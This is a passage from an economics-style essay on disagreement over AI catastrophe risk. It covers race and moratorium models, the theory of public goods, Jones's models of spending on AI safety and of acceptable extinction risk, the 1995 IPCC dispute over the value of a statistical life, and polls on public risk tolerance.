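- *I* be what the leader pays to deploy

The expected payoffs are:

- leader: (1 − *S*)*pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*
- follower: *SpV* − (1 − *p*)*D*

A country compares the two. Subtracting the second from the first gives the advantage of leading:

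(1 − 2*S*)*pV* − *I*

A country suffers the disaster whether it led or followed, so *D* cancels out and the size of the disaster doesn't affect which position the country prefers. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

Some made-up numbers show how strange the result is. Let the AI be worth 100, with nothing for the follower, an 80% chance that it is safe and a deployment cost of 10:

| Cost of disaster to each country | Leader's expected payoff | Follower's expected payoff | Advantage of leading |
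|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −130 | −200 | 70 |
| 10,000 | −1,930 | −2,000 | 70 |

Both countries expect a terrible result, yet each still prefers to go first. In the first row, a country with no rival would deploy only if the AI were worth at least 262.5, whereas a racing country would deploy for anything above 12.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". It grows as the disaster gets worse, because the first value rises while the second stays the same.

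Fear of disaster can even speed up the race. If each country believes its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, the advantage of leading rises from 70 to 170 in the first row, and it now increases with *D*. Tan finds this sort of reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

The model assumes two identical countries that care only about average outcomes, a prize that goes almost entirely to the winner, and a disaster that harms both equally. Tan thinks adding more players would not change the main result. Unequal harm probably wouldn't either, since each country compares its own two payoffs and its own loss appears in both. The winner-takes-all assumption matters much more. In the first row, if a treaty guaranteed the follower about 49% of the AI's value, neither country would want to deploy until their combined expected benefits outweighed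 the expected harm.

The argument depends most on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway. The comparison leaves out a world in which nobody deploys, where each country would get 0 instead of −130 or −200. Tan defends this by saying that the model describes a race already under way, in which a rival accelerates by default. That may be true of some races. But if a country could make its restraint depend on its rival's, and the rival believed it, the size of the disaster would matter again.

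*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Gan (2026), models companies instead of countries. Each of three labs adds to a danger that threatens them all. A lab has some reason to be careful, but it counts only its own third of the harm that its speed causes, and arriving early improves its chance of a commercial prize. In the model, racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates AI engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. Under a common rule chosen to maximise the labs' joint value, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. Mostly because of the prize, a racing lab will accept another month of delay only if that month removes 33 times as much danger as the group would require.

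These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The 75% comes from another group's worked example, and Gan sets the strength of competition so that the labs race at the speed the example assumes. The model also leaves out what customers lose while they wait.

In Gan's model, if every lab immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. Publication would make the private prize more like a public good. But the catastrophe in the model is AI escaping human control. If the danger is instead terrorists using AI, publishing everything would give them what the early-access list was meant to keep from them.

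### The shared interest in avoiding the worst

A defender of premise 1 can accept all this and point out that the race is bad for the racers too. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that winners and losers alike face extinction or permanent disempowerment, so even the current leaders may expect to lose from an uncoordinated race. The paper says this depends on catastrophe being likely and severe enough to outweigh the gains from winning, and on the people in charge taking that risk into account. It calls the second assumption more tenuous.

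Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve each state's own interest. They count a safe victory as 1 and assume that a state that races accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe. In a simplified version of their reasoning, two equal states that both pause each have an even chance of eventually winning, which is worth 0.5. If one races instead and is sure to win unless there is a catastrophe, it can expect 0.85 minus 15% of the harm a catastrophe would do. Pausing is then better if the catastrophe is more than about 2.3 times as bad as victory is good, as extinction presumably is.

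Their full model allows for one state being ahead and for doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence. If the states consider a catastrophe bad enough, both pause. If they consider it somewhat less bad, each may pause only if it trusts the other to do so, or the leader may pause while the laggard races to catch up. If they consider it much less bad, both race. The outlook is worse in Tan's model because a country that holds back in that model does nothing to reduce the danger. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether one country's restraint makes a disaster less likely, either directly or by persuading its rival to stop.

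Roussel and colleagues also argue that people see losing control as increasingly harmful. They cite open letters from researchers and a poll in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. This is decent evidence about researchers and the American public, but weaker evidence about the governments that would have to keep the agreement. A literature survey, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), finds that papers on race incentives largely agree that competition undermines safety and disagree mainly about whether anyone can make cooperation credible and enforceable. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives reasons to doubt that anyone can: countries may sign an agreement and continue in secret, and a change of government in the United States ended a 2023 requirement that companies share safety details.

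In Gan's model, the common rule benefits all the competing labs, even one that starts ahead. Every lab that survives keeps a business worth 1, and the winner also gets a prize worth 3, so three evenly matched labs each have an expected payoff of 2 if there is no catastrophe. After allowing for the risk and the delay, each lab's expected payoff is more than three times as high under the common rule as in the race. A lab that starts a year ahead has a 55% chance of the prize in the race, but its expected payoff would still be about two and a half times as high under a rule that erased its lead.

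That conclusion depends on the 75%, though. If racing carried only a 5% chance of catastrophe, the leading lab could expect about 2.5 from the race and at most 2 from the rule, even if the rule removed all the danger and caused no delay.

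## Why people can disagree about the amount of a shared good

People who all want to avoid a catastrophe may still disagree about how much precaution is enough. Governments can require one month of safety testing or twelve, and they can spend a thousandth of national income on preventing disasters or a tenth. Premise 2, that providing a public good leaves no losers, seems plausible if the world either has safety or lacks it, but these choices are about how much precaution to take.

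### One amount for everyone

You can buy less bread than your neighbour, but you can't choose to receive less of a public good. People differ in how much national defence they want and how much air pollution they will tolerate, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* explains, but once a government sets the level of either, everyone gets that level. The reference entry *public good* calls this "impossibility of rejection" and gives the example of an army, which protects pacifists too.

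A new streetlight can make a household sleep worse, and this kind of harm is common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that it is "rarely if ever the case" that providing what people usually call public goods leaves nobody worse off.

The economist Paul Samuelson worked out the efficient amount of a public good in a 1954 paper. A loaf of bread feeds one household, so it is worth baking if one household will pay what it costs. An extra month of safety testing protects everybody at once, so its value is the sum of what it is worth to each person. Economists call the amount that someone would give for one more unit their marginal willingness to pay. Under the Samuelson condition, a government should keep adding units until:

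sum of everyone's marginal willingness to pay = marginal cost (the cost of one more unit)

Up to that point, each extra month is worth more to people in total than what they give up for it, and after that it is worth less. The amount that meets the condition therefore has the highest total net benefit, but it may not be the amount that any particular person wants.

### Three groups and a testing period

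Suppose a government has to decide how long a company must test a new AI model before releasing it. The public has three groups of equal size, and testing makes each safer by the same amount. Testers find the worst faults in the first month and less in later months, so *m* months of testing are worth 12*m* − *m*²/2 to each group.

The groups differ only in what they lose while they wait. The first has no use for the model and loses nothing. The second would use it to earn money and loses 6 a month. The third needs a medicine that the model may help to design, and it loses 11 a month. These are the results for several lengths of testing, in made-up units:

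| Months of testing | First group | Second group | Third group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 11.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 17.5 |
| 2 | 22 | 10 | 0 | 32 |
| 6 | 54 | 18 | −12 | 60 |
| 6.3 | 55.9 | 17.9 | −13.7 | 60.2 |
| 12 | 72 | 0 | −60 | 12 |

After *m* months of testing, another month is worth 12 − *m* to each group, so each wants testing to continue until that value falls to its own monthly cost. The first group wants 12 months, the second wants 6 and the third wants 1. Under the Samuelson condition, the groups' combined benefit from another month equals their combined cost, giving 3(12 − *m*) = 17, so their total net benefit is highest at about 6.3 months. At that length, the third group is about 13.7 units worse off than with no testing.

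The groups agree that a test shorter than one month should be longer, because they would all gain. Between one and twelve months they disagree, because any change in length hurts somebody. In the part of this range between one and two months, the third group would like a shorter test but still prefers the test to none. Beyond twelve months the groups agree again, since all of them want a shorter test.

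The three groups agree on all the facts, including the size of the danger and what testing achieves, so even an expert with perfect knowledge of these couldn't settle their argument by telling them more. A vote would settle it at six months, because two of the three groups prefer six months to any other length you could propose. Six months brings the total very close to the best possible, but it leaves the third group 12 units worse off.

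The third group's losses come from the delay, not the safety, as a defender of premise 2 might point out. But nobody in the example can have the safety without the delay, so the government is choosing both together.

### Charging people what the good is worth to them

The three groups would agree under a scheme proposed by the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl, which charges each person for a public good at a rate equal to what the last unit is worth to that person. In the example, the last month of a 6.3-month test is worth about 5.67 to each group, and the three amounts add up to the monthly cost of 17. If each group bears 5.67 a month, each wants 6.3 months of testing and ends up about 20 units better off. But the first group would have to pay 5.67 a month although the delay costs it nothing, and nearly all of that money would go to the third group.

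So the right division of costs can make premise 2 true of a public good, though people might not actually make the payments it requires. If a good meets the Samuelson condition, some division of its costs would leave everyone better off, but the actual division may not.

A well-known flaw in Lindahl's scheme is that the government can't see what the good is worth to people, and people who expect to pay according to their answers have a reason to give low ones. Suppose the first group understates the value of each month by 3. The government then calculates that 5.3 months is best and charges the group only 3.67 a month. The group's gain rises from 20 to about 30, while the gains of the other two fall to about 14. If all three groups do the same, testing lasts only 3.3 months and each gains about 15.6, less than if all had been honest.

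People may be more honest than this suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the economist Leif Johansen, who found little evidence that people systematically misstate their preferences in elections. In experiments where each player can keep money or put it into a shared pot that benefits the whole group, players typically contribute 40% to 60% of what would be best for the group, although a purely selfish player would contribute nothing. But their contributions fall when they play repeatedly. A company that deals with a regulator every year also gets practice, and it knows far more than the regulator about what a month's delay would cost it.

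Economists have designed schemes that remove the reason to lie. Under the Groves–Clarke mechanism, each person states the net value of the good to them, the government provides it if the total is at least zero, and each person then receives a payment equal to the sum of what the others stated. No one can gain by lying, but the payments can be very large. If two people each value a good at 100 and split its cost of 150, each gains 25. Each would also receive a payment of 25, which raises the total cost by a third.

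Even honest people can't say how much a shared good is worth to them if they don't know. It is hard to say what national defence is worth to you, and harder to put a figure on a slightly lower chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.

### How much to spend on AI risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Jones (2025) has tried to calculate such a figure without asking people directly. He begins with Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Americans cut back economic activity in response, at a cost of nearly 4% of GDP. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI is at least as large, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable. Jones doesn't put much weight on the comparison, since the pandemic was short and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount.

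The main argument uses the value of a statistical life, which is the total a population would pay for small cuts in each person's risk of death that together avoid one death. American government agencies use a value of about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). A figure this high can make sense because the money protects all the years the person has left. If the danger is ten or twenty years away, people could spread the cost over that time, at 5% to 10% of income a year.

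But that is the value of removing the whole risk, and spending may remove only part of it. In Jones's formula, the amount spent on safety, relative to the amount left for ordinary consumption, should equal three things multiplied together:

- **Effectiveness:** the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%
- **Risk:** the probability of extinction that remains at that level of spending
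- **Value of life:** the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption

Jones first multiplies three cautious numbers, an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a life worth 180 years of consumption ($10 million divided by $56,000), to get 1.8%. The full model is less cautious. In it, Jones assumes that the risk of extinction in ten years' time is 1%, that money could remove half of this risk, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

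The answer changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Best annual spending (% of GDP) | Risk that remains (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8 | 0.67 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20 |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93 |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2 | 0.93 |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78 |
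| Danger is 20 years away | 10.2 | 0.62 |
| Future people count, as many as are alive now | 29.5 | 0.56 |

The baseline justifies large sums without counting future generations, so Bostrom's argument about the enormous number of future lives isn't necessary. Counting even a modest number of future people nearly doubles the justified spending.

In this model, the best amount to spend can also be zero. As a rough test, Jones multiplies the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove (0.5) by the number of years available (10) and by the value of removing that risk, measured in years of income (0.6). Spending is worthwhile only if the product is above 1, and here it is 3. If the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the product would be 0.3 and the best amount would be zero.

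The same test gives a different result for a small country. If a year of American GDP would remove half of the removable risk, a year of GDP from a country with a tenth of America's population and the same income per person would remove only about 7%. The product falls to about 0.4, so the smaller country should spend nothing if it were acting alone, even though each of its citizens would gain as much from a safer world as each American would.

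Jones then runs the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including initial risks between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP. It is at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in nearly all the rest. These proportions depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they can't be read as the probability that spending would be worthwhile. The effectiveness of spending is the weakest input, since nobody has measured how much an extra billion dollars would lower the risk.

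Experts could narrow some of these disagreements by learning more about the danger or about which safety measures work. More research won't determine how much weight to give future people, though. The model also can't tell us who would lose, because it contains a single representative person who pays all the costs and gets all the benefits. It is like the example with only the "Total" column. (Jones's earlier model, on how much risk is worth accepting for faster growth, asks a different question.)

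### What a life is worth in a rich country and a poor one

The value of a statistical life is based on what people would pay to reduce their risk of death, so it depends on what they can afford. *The Use of Average Damages*, part of a 2001 report by the United Nations' climate panel (IPCC), explains the calculation. If each of 100,000 people would pay $10 to lower their risk of death by one in 100,000, together they would pay $1 million to prevent one death on average, which is the value of a statistical life. If people in a poorer country would pay only $1 each for the same protection, the value there is $100,000.

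A lower value of life justifies spending less to reduce the same risk. Removing a 1% risk of death is worth $15,000 per person if a life is valued at $1.5 million, but only $1,000 if it is valued at $100,000. A precaution that costs $5,000 per person would then be worthwhile in the first country but not in the second, although both face the same danger. The gap may disappear if we measure spending as a share of income. Jones's formula uses the value of life relative to annual consumption, so if both are fifteen times lower in the poor country, it gives the same percentage. But people with very little money may be less willing to give up a given percentage of it, and many precautions are no cheaper in a poor country.

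The figures of $1.5 million and $100,000 are real, and they caused a diplomatic row in 1995. The climate panel had asked a team of economists, including David Pearce of University College London, to estimate the damage from global warming. The team put the damage from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 1.5% to 2% of the world economy. Some estimates of the cost of cutting emissions were higher, so governments could have concluded that doing nothing was cheaper. *One Western life is worth 15 in the Third World* (Lean, 1995) reports that the economists' own documents described the calculations as "controversial".

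India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, called them "absurd and discriminatory" in a letter to other ministers. The journalist Fred Pearce (1995) reports in *Global row over value of human life* that delegates from India, China, Brazil, Cuba and other countries vetoed the summary of the work at a meeting in Geneva that July. They wanted every life to have the same value, preferably the higher one. The panel's rules required the summary to reflect the economists' chapter, and the economists refused to change it. David Pearce described the dispute as "scientific correctness versus political correctness".

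He told Times Higher Education that the chapter only reported that people value risks differently, partly depending on their income. If governments used the rich countries' value everywhere, he said, "We would end up allocating all our national income to life-saving." He accepted that a common value might be legitimate, but said the panel hadn't asked for one and that averaging the values wouldn't change the overall conclusions much. The critics replied that the choice of values changed everything. One of them, Aubrey Meyer of the Global Commons Institute, a London pressure group, also pointed out that the panel was inconsistent, because it assumed that poor countries would become richer when it forecast emissions but that they would stay poor when it valued lives.

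Both sides could be right about the effect of a common value, because they had different common values in mind. Suppose warming kills 100 people in rich countries and 900 in poor ones:

| Value of each life | Total damage | Poor countries' share |
|---|---|---|
| $1.5 million in rich countries, $100,000 in poor ones | $240 million | 38% |
| The average, $240,000, for everyone | $240 million | 90% |
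| $1.5 million for everyone | $1,500 million | 90% |

Averaging does not change the total but greatly increases the poor countries' share of it. Using the higher value for everyone multiplies the total by more than six.

The final version of the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers*, which governments approved in Montreal that October, states that there is "no consensus about how to value statistical lives" or how to add them up across countries. It adds that valuing every life at the global average could leave the estimate of total damage unchanged, while valuing every life at the rich countries' level would make it several times larger. Three of the chapter's economists, Fankhauser, Tol and Pearce, later found in *Extensions and alternatives to climate change impact valuation* (1998) that their damage estimates were "quite sensitive" to such assumptions.

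The IPCC's 2001 report described using one average value, about $1 million, for everyone. The IPCC acknowledged that this isn't what individuals would actually pay, and justified the average as a way to give more weight to people with low incomes. By 2007 it was describing a uniform average as its recommendation, "in order to treat all human beings as equal". The IPCC thus moved from measuring what people would pay to applying a moral rule about how much each person should count. That rule may well be better, but economists can't derive it from data.

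In 1995 a higher value of life suited poor countries because it strengthened the case for cutting emissions and because rich countries had agreed to act first. With AI, a high common value of life could commit poor countries to more precaution than their own citizens want if they have to bear much of the cost themselves.

### How far the agreement might reach

A defender of premise 2 can reply that these disagreements are about amounts of precaution far above what anyone provides today. In the three-group example, if the current rule required only a week of testing, all three groups would want more. Jones takes a similar view of spending. "The right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now", he told Gilson (2026), a writer for Stanford's business school. Even 1% of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year. Someone who thinks 6% is right and someone who thinks 16% is right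 can both support the first 1% and postpone their argument until spending approaches 6%.

This is a good reply for research spending. The estimates also hold up under some more pessimistic assumptions. By Jones's rough test, the best amount would drop to zero only if the value of an American life fell below about $3.3 million, with his other assumptions unchanged. If most people's preferred amounts are well above current spending, experts could recommend the next increase without choosing between winners and losers, provided people accept how the bill is shared.

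The reply doesn't work for everyone. A person who combines several pessimistic assumptions, for example that the risk is small and that money does little to reduce it, will want to spend nothing, which is the best amount in a third of Jones's runs of the model. The reply is also weaker for precautions that slow AI down, because the losses from a delay fall on whoever is waiting, whereas taxpayers can share the cost of a research programme. In the example, the first month of testing benefits everyone because the third group loses only 11 a month while it waits. If it lost 13, it would be worse off from the first day of testing, and there would be no range of agreement. The range would also disappear if the second group thought the danger was only a third as large as the other groups believe, because even the first days of testing would then be worth less to it than the income it gave up.

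## How much risk different people and countries accept

The three groups in the testing example agreed about how dangerous the model was. Real people disagree about that, and also about how much danger is worth accepting. The two disagreements are easy to confuse because they can lead to the same vote.

Suppose a committee of three must decide whether to release a model that might help cure several diseases. Anna thinks it carries a 2% chance of catastrophe and would accept at most 1%. Ben also thinks the chance is 2%, but he would accept up to 5% for the sake of the cures. Carla, like Anna, would accept at most 1%, but she thinks the chance is only 0.1%. Ben and Carla vote for release and Anna votes against it.

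Anna and Carla disagree about a fact, so better evidence could lead them to agree. Anna and Ben differ in their risk tolerance, which is the highest probability of catastrophe a person would accept in return for a given benefit. They will still disagree unless the evidence moves their shared estimate below 1% or above 5%. Premise 3, that the decision depends on knowledge, fits Anna's dispute with Carla but not her dispute with Ben.

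### How far apart the estimates are

Experts disagree greatly about how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, who thinks it is effectively zero.

Many well-known estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe fall between 10% and 25%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, thinks the chance of human extinction within a decade is over 10%. Geoffrey Hinton has estimated 10% to 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Professional forecasters tend to give lower numbers. In *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026), the psychologist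 Noetel cites a range of 2% to 12% by 2100 from forecasters with good records in prediction tournaments.

Some of this spread comes from the wording, since "really, really badly" covers more than extinction and 2100 is further off than the next decade. But experts disagree widely even when asked similar questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, as Kestin and Soares (2026) note in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers.

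Kestin and Soares put a similar question to people who came to a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 who answered both before and after the event, the median estimate afterwards was 70%. People who choose to attend such an event are not typical, and the question was about what would happen if AI development continued unimpeded. Still, a government that asks "the experts" for an estimate could get very different numbers depending on whom it invites.

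More knowledge might narrow the gap. The 2025 survey of experts found that those who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. Learning more may make people worry more, or people who already worry may be more likely to learn about AI safety.

### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

Before calculating how much to spend on AI safety, the economist Jones asked how large a risk would be worth taking for faster growth. He gave his answer in a working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), and published it in a journal the next year as *The AI Dilemma* (2024).

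In his simplest model, AI makes everyone's consumption grow at a rate *g* for each year that people use it. Each year of use also carries a probability *δ* of killing everyone. Society chooses the number of years, *T*, and then switches the AI off and lives at the level of consumption it has reached. If consumption starts at *c*<sub>0</sub>, then:

- consumption after *T* years = *c*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>*gT*</sup>
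- probability of surviving = e<sup>−*δT*</sup>

To keep the mathematics simple, Jones lets all the growth and all the danger arrive at once.

Society should use the AI for a little longer as long as the extra growth is worth more than the lives at risk. Let *v* be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The rule is to continue while:

*δ* × *v* ≤ *g*

For an average American, Jones values a year of life at about $250,000 and a year's consumption at about $40,000, so *v*, the ratio of the two, is about 6. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% risk of death, using it for another year adds 10% of a year's consumption. The expected loss is 1% of 6, or 6% of a year's consumption, so using it is worthwhile. But *v* rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less need of more money. They should stop using AI when *v* reaches 10, because the expected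 loss then equals the gain.

How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called the coefficient of relative risk aversion. When it is 1, every doubling of a person's consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. When it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and when it is 3, a quarter as much. These are Jones's results for 10% growth and a 1% annual risk:

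| Risk aversion | Years of use | Consumption at the end (today = 1) | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

Even if they face the same technology and agree on all the probabilities, a society of the first type would take a one-in-three chance of ending humanity to become 55 times richer, while a society of the third type would stop after less than two and a half years.

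If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, another year of use costs 12% of consumption and gains only 10%, so all three societies refuse to start. The decision therefore depends as much on the estimated risk as on how much risk a society will tolerate, and Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration. He also assumes a generous growth rate, about five times the US rate over the past 150 years.

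The model also assumes no growth when the AI is off, which makes AI look better than it should. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, adds ordinary growth of 2% a year when the AI is off and spreads the risk over time. In one case, these changes cut the best period of use from 37 years to 15, and in another, society no longer uses the AI at all.

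### When the prize is a longer life

Jones's second model includes ordinary growth, and it also lets AI improve medicine. Society now makes a single choice, to adopt AI for good or never to adopt it, and the whole risk arrives at once. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately, and mortality may also fall by half, which gives a life expectancy of 200. The table shows the largest risk of extinction that society should accept:

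| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Infinite wealth adds little in the lower rows because, when risk aversion is above 1, there is a limit to how much wellbeing consumption can bring. With a risk aversion of 2, an average American already has six-sevenths of the maximum. Infinite consumption would supply the last seventh, but ordinary growth would eventually supply much of that anyway. After discounting, ordinary growth accounts for half of the seventh, so infinite consumption adds the other half, which is one-fourteenth, or 7.1%.

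Longer life has no such ceiling. As Jones puts it, falling mortality is "in the same units" as extinction, because both are about whether people are alive. With his discount rate, halving mortality makes the future worth a third more, and that alone would justify a risk of 25%. So a cautious society that would refuse a 5% risk for money might accept more than 25% for medicine. (How much an individual gains from medicine also depends on age and illness.)

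Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With a risk aversion of 2 and infinite consumption, a much lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if mortality stays the same, because there is more future to lose. If mortality halves, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because so many future people would enjoy longer lives. Two people who both care about future generations could therefore disagree sharply about whether to accept the risk.

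Jones points out that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person has the same chance of dying either way. Many people feel that extinction is worse because it also ends everything people share and would have passed on, so they should accept less risk than the table suggests.

### The same gamble for a richer and a poorer person

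People with the same attitude to risk can still disagree about how much risk to accept if some are richer than others. Jones observes that people in the poorest countries, and Americans on low incomes, would be more willing to gamble with their lives for much higher living standards. He gives the reason in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an interview with the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research: "Getting an extra thousand dollars is really valuable when you're poor".

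He gives no numbers for this, but his formulas supply them. With a risk aversion of 2, the value of a year of life is:

*v* = 7*c* − 1

where *c* is a person's consumption as a multiple of the American average. For a person with average consumption, *v* is 6. For a person with half of that, it is 2.5.

Now let AI bring 10% growth and a 2% annual risk. For the average person, another year of use costs 2% of 6, or 12%, which is more than the 10% it gains, so this person refuses. For the poorer person it costs only 2% of 2.5, or 5%. The poorer person will therefore want to continue until *v* reaches 5, which happens when consumption has risen from 0.5 to about 0.86 of today's average. That takes about 5.4 years and brings a total extinction risk of about 10%. The same calculation for other cases gives:

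| Consumption (US average = 1) | Value of a year of life | Use at 1% annual risk | Use at 2% annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 11.5 years, total risk 11% | 5.4 years, total risk 10% |
| 1 | 6 | 4.5 years, total risk 4% | None |
| 2 | 13 | None | None |

The middle row gives Jones's own results, and the other two rows are calculations from his model. The differences between the rows count against premise 2, because the same decision applies to richer and poorer people. Even if two people have the same utility function and the same beliefs about AI, running the AI for 5.4 years at a 2% annual risk raises expected wellbeing by about 5% for the one with half the average consumption and lowers it by about 4% for the one with average consumption. If nobody runs it, the poorer person misses that gain.

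The model assumes that growth raises everyone's consumption by the same percentage. But the owners of AI companies might take most of the gains. If the poorer person's consumption grew by less than 5% a year, both people would refuse a 2% annual risk. How much risk a poor country accepts should therefore depend on the share of the benefits it expects.

The formula also fails for the very poor. Jones notes that a year of life should be worth at least a year's consumption, since you have to be alive to consume anything. Below about $11,400 a year the formula gives less than that, and below about $5,700 it gives a negative number, which implies that people at that level would be better off dead. Billions of people live on less and plainly don't think so. The model gives a good reason to expect poorer people to accept more risk, but we can't use it to estimate how much more in the poorest countries.

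### What people say they would accept

To measure risk tolerance, researchers have to give survey respondents a fixed probability of catastrophe and ask whether they would accept it. Otherwise, the researchers can't tell whether respondents disagree about how likely catastrophe is or about how much risk is acceptable.

The Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA) asked 933 Australians in 2025 what risks from AI they would accept. Noetel reports that half of them would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lives by 20 years. Four-fifths would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk from 5% to 0.5%. A majority supported even delays of 50 years.

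These people accept much less risk than Jones's models would justify. In one of his examples, with no discounting, doubling everyone's lifespan would justify a 50% risk of extinction. By the same arithmetic, lengthening an 80-year life to 100 years would justify a 20% risk, yet half of the Australians refused a 1% risk. Some may value the survival of humanity above their own extra years, as Jones suspected. Others may not have believed that AI would deliver the benefits. The cure was also hypothetical, so they lost nothing by refusing it.

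Everyone in the survey was offered the same benefits at the same risk, and about half refused. An expert could tell the respondents whether a real system carries a 1% risk, but they would still disagree about whether to release it.

People's answers also depend on whether the question mentions benefits. In the same survey, 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is one in 30 million per flight. At least four in ten respondents must therefore have expected airline-level safety but not ruled out a 1% chance of catastrophe. A law based on the aviation answer would set a far stricter limit than one based on the catastrophe answer.

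Most polls ask how worried people are, not how much risk they would accept. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of American adults, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Someone who is "very concerned" may think extinction is likely, or may think it is very unlikely but find even a tiny chance intolerable.

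Other common questions have the same problem:

- **Opportunity or risk:** *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people to place AI on a seven-point scale from "Always an opportunity" to "Always a risk". An answer of 6 may come from a high estimate of the danger or from a low opinion of the benefits.
- **Risks against benefits:** The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, found in 2026 that 64% of Australians thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, up 12 points since 2024. The risks could include job losses and deepfakes as well as catastrophe.
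- **Extinction:** In Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025), a text-message survey of 3,543 adults, 25% believed that AI presents a risk of human extinction within twenty years. This comes closer to measuring an estimate, but it doesn't ask how large the risk is or whether it is worth taking.

Quinnipiac's most useful question included a tradeoff: 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and only 9% were opposed. That is strong agreement about the direction of policy. But the question didn't specify the length of the delay or the size of the risk, so the 86% could include both people who would wait a month and people who would wait for decades.

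Worry can also change quickly in one political group and not another. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned about this outcome rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Follesdal and Hix argued that people work out what they want partly by hearing rival parties argue, and this divergence may be an early sign of that. An agency that had based its risk limit on public opinion in 2023 would already no longer reflect the views of many liberals.

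### Comparing countries, incomes and experts

Nobody seems to have published a survey that asks people in rich and poor countries, or rich and poor people in the same country, what probability of catastrophe they would accept. Jones's prediction about them therefore remains untested.

The closest evidence is about the benefits people see in AI. The Australian Computer Society reports that in a 2025 global study led by trust researcher Nicole Gillespie, 55% of Australians said they had experienced benefits from AI, compared with 73% of people globally. Only 30% of Australians thought the benefits outweighed the risks. People who already see benefits may well accept more danger to get more of them. But they may be thinking of benefits like faster paperwork, so their answers are weak evidence of whether they would risk extinction.

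The evidence for comparing experts with the public is no stronger. In a Quinnipiac poll, 30% of Americans wanted AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. AI researchers seem to lean the same way. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In the 2023 survey, by contrast, 15.6% of researchers thought much faster progress would be best for humanity's future, and only 4.8% preferred much slower progress.

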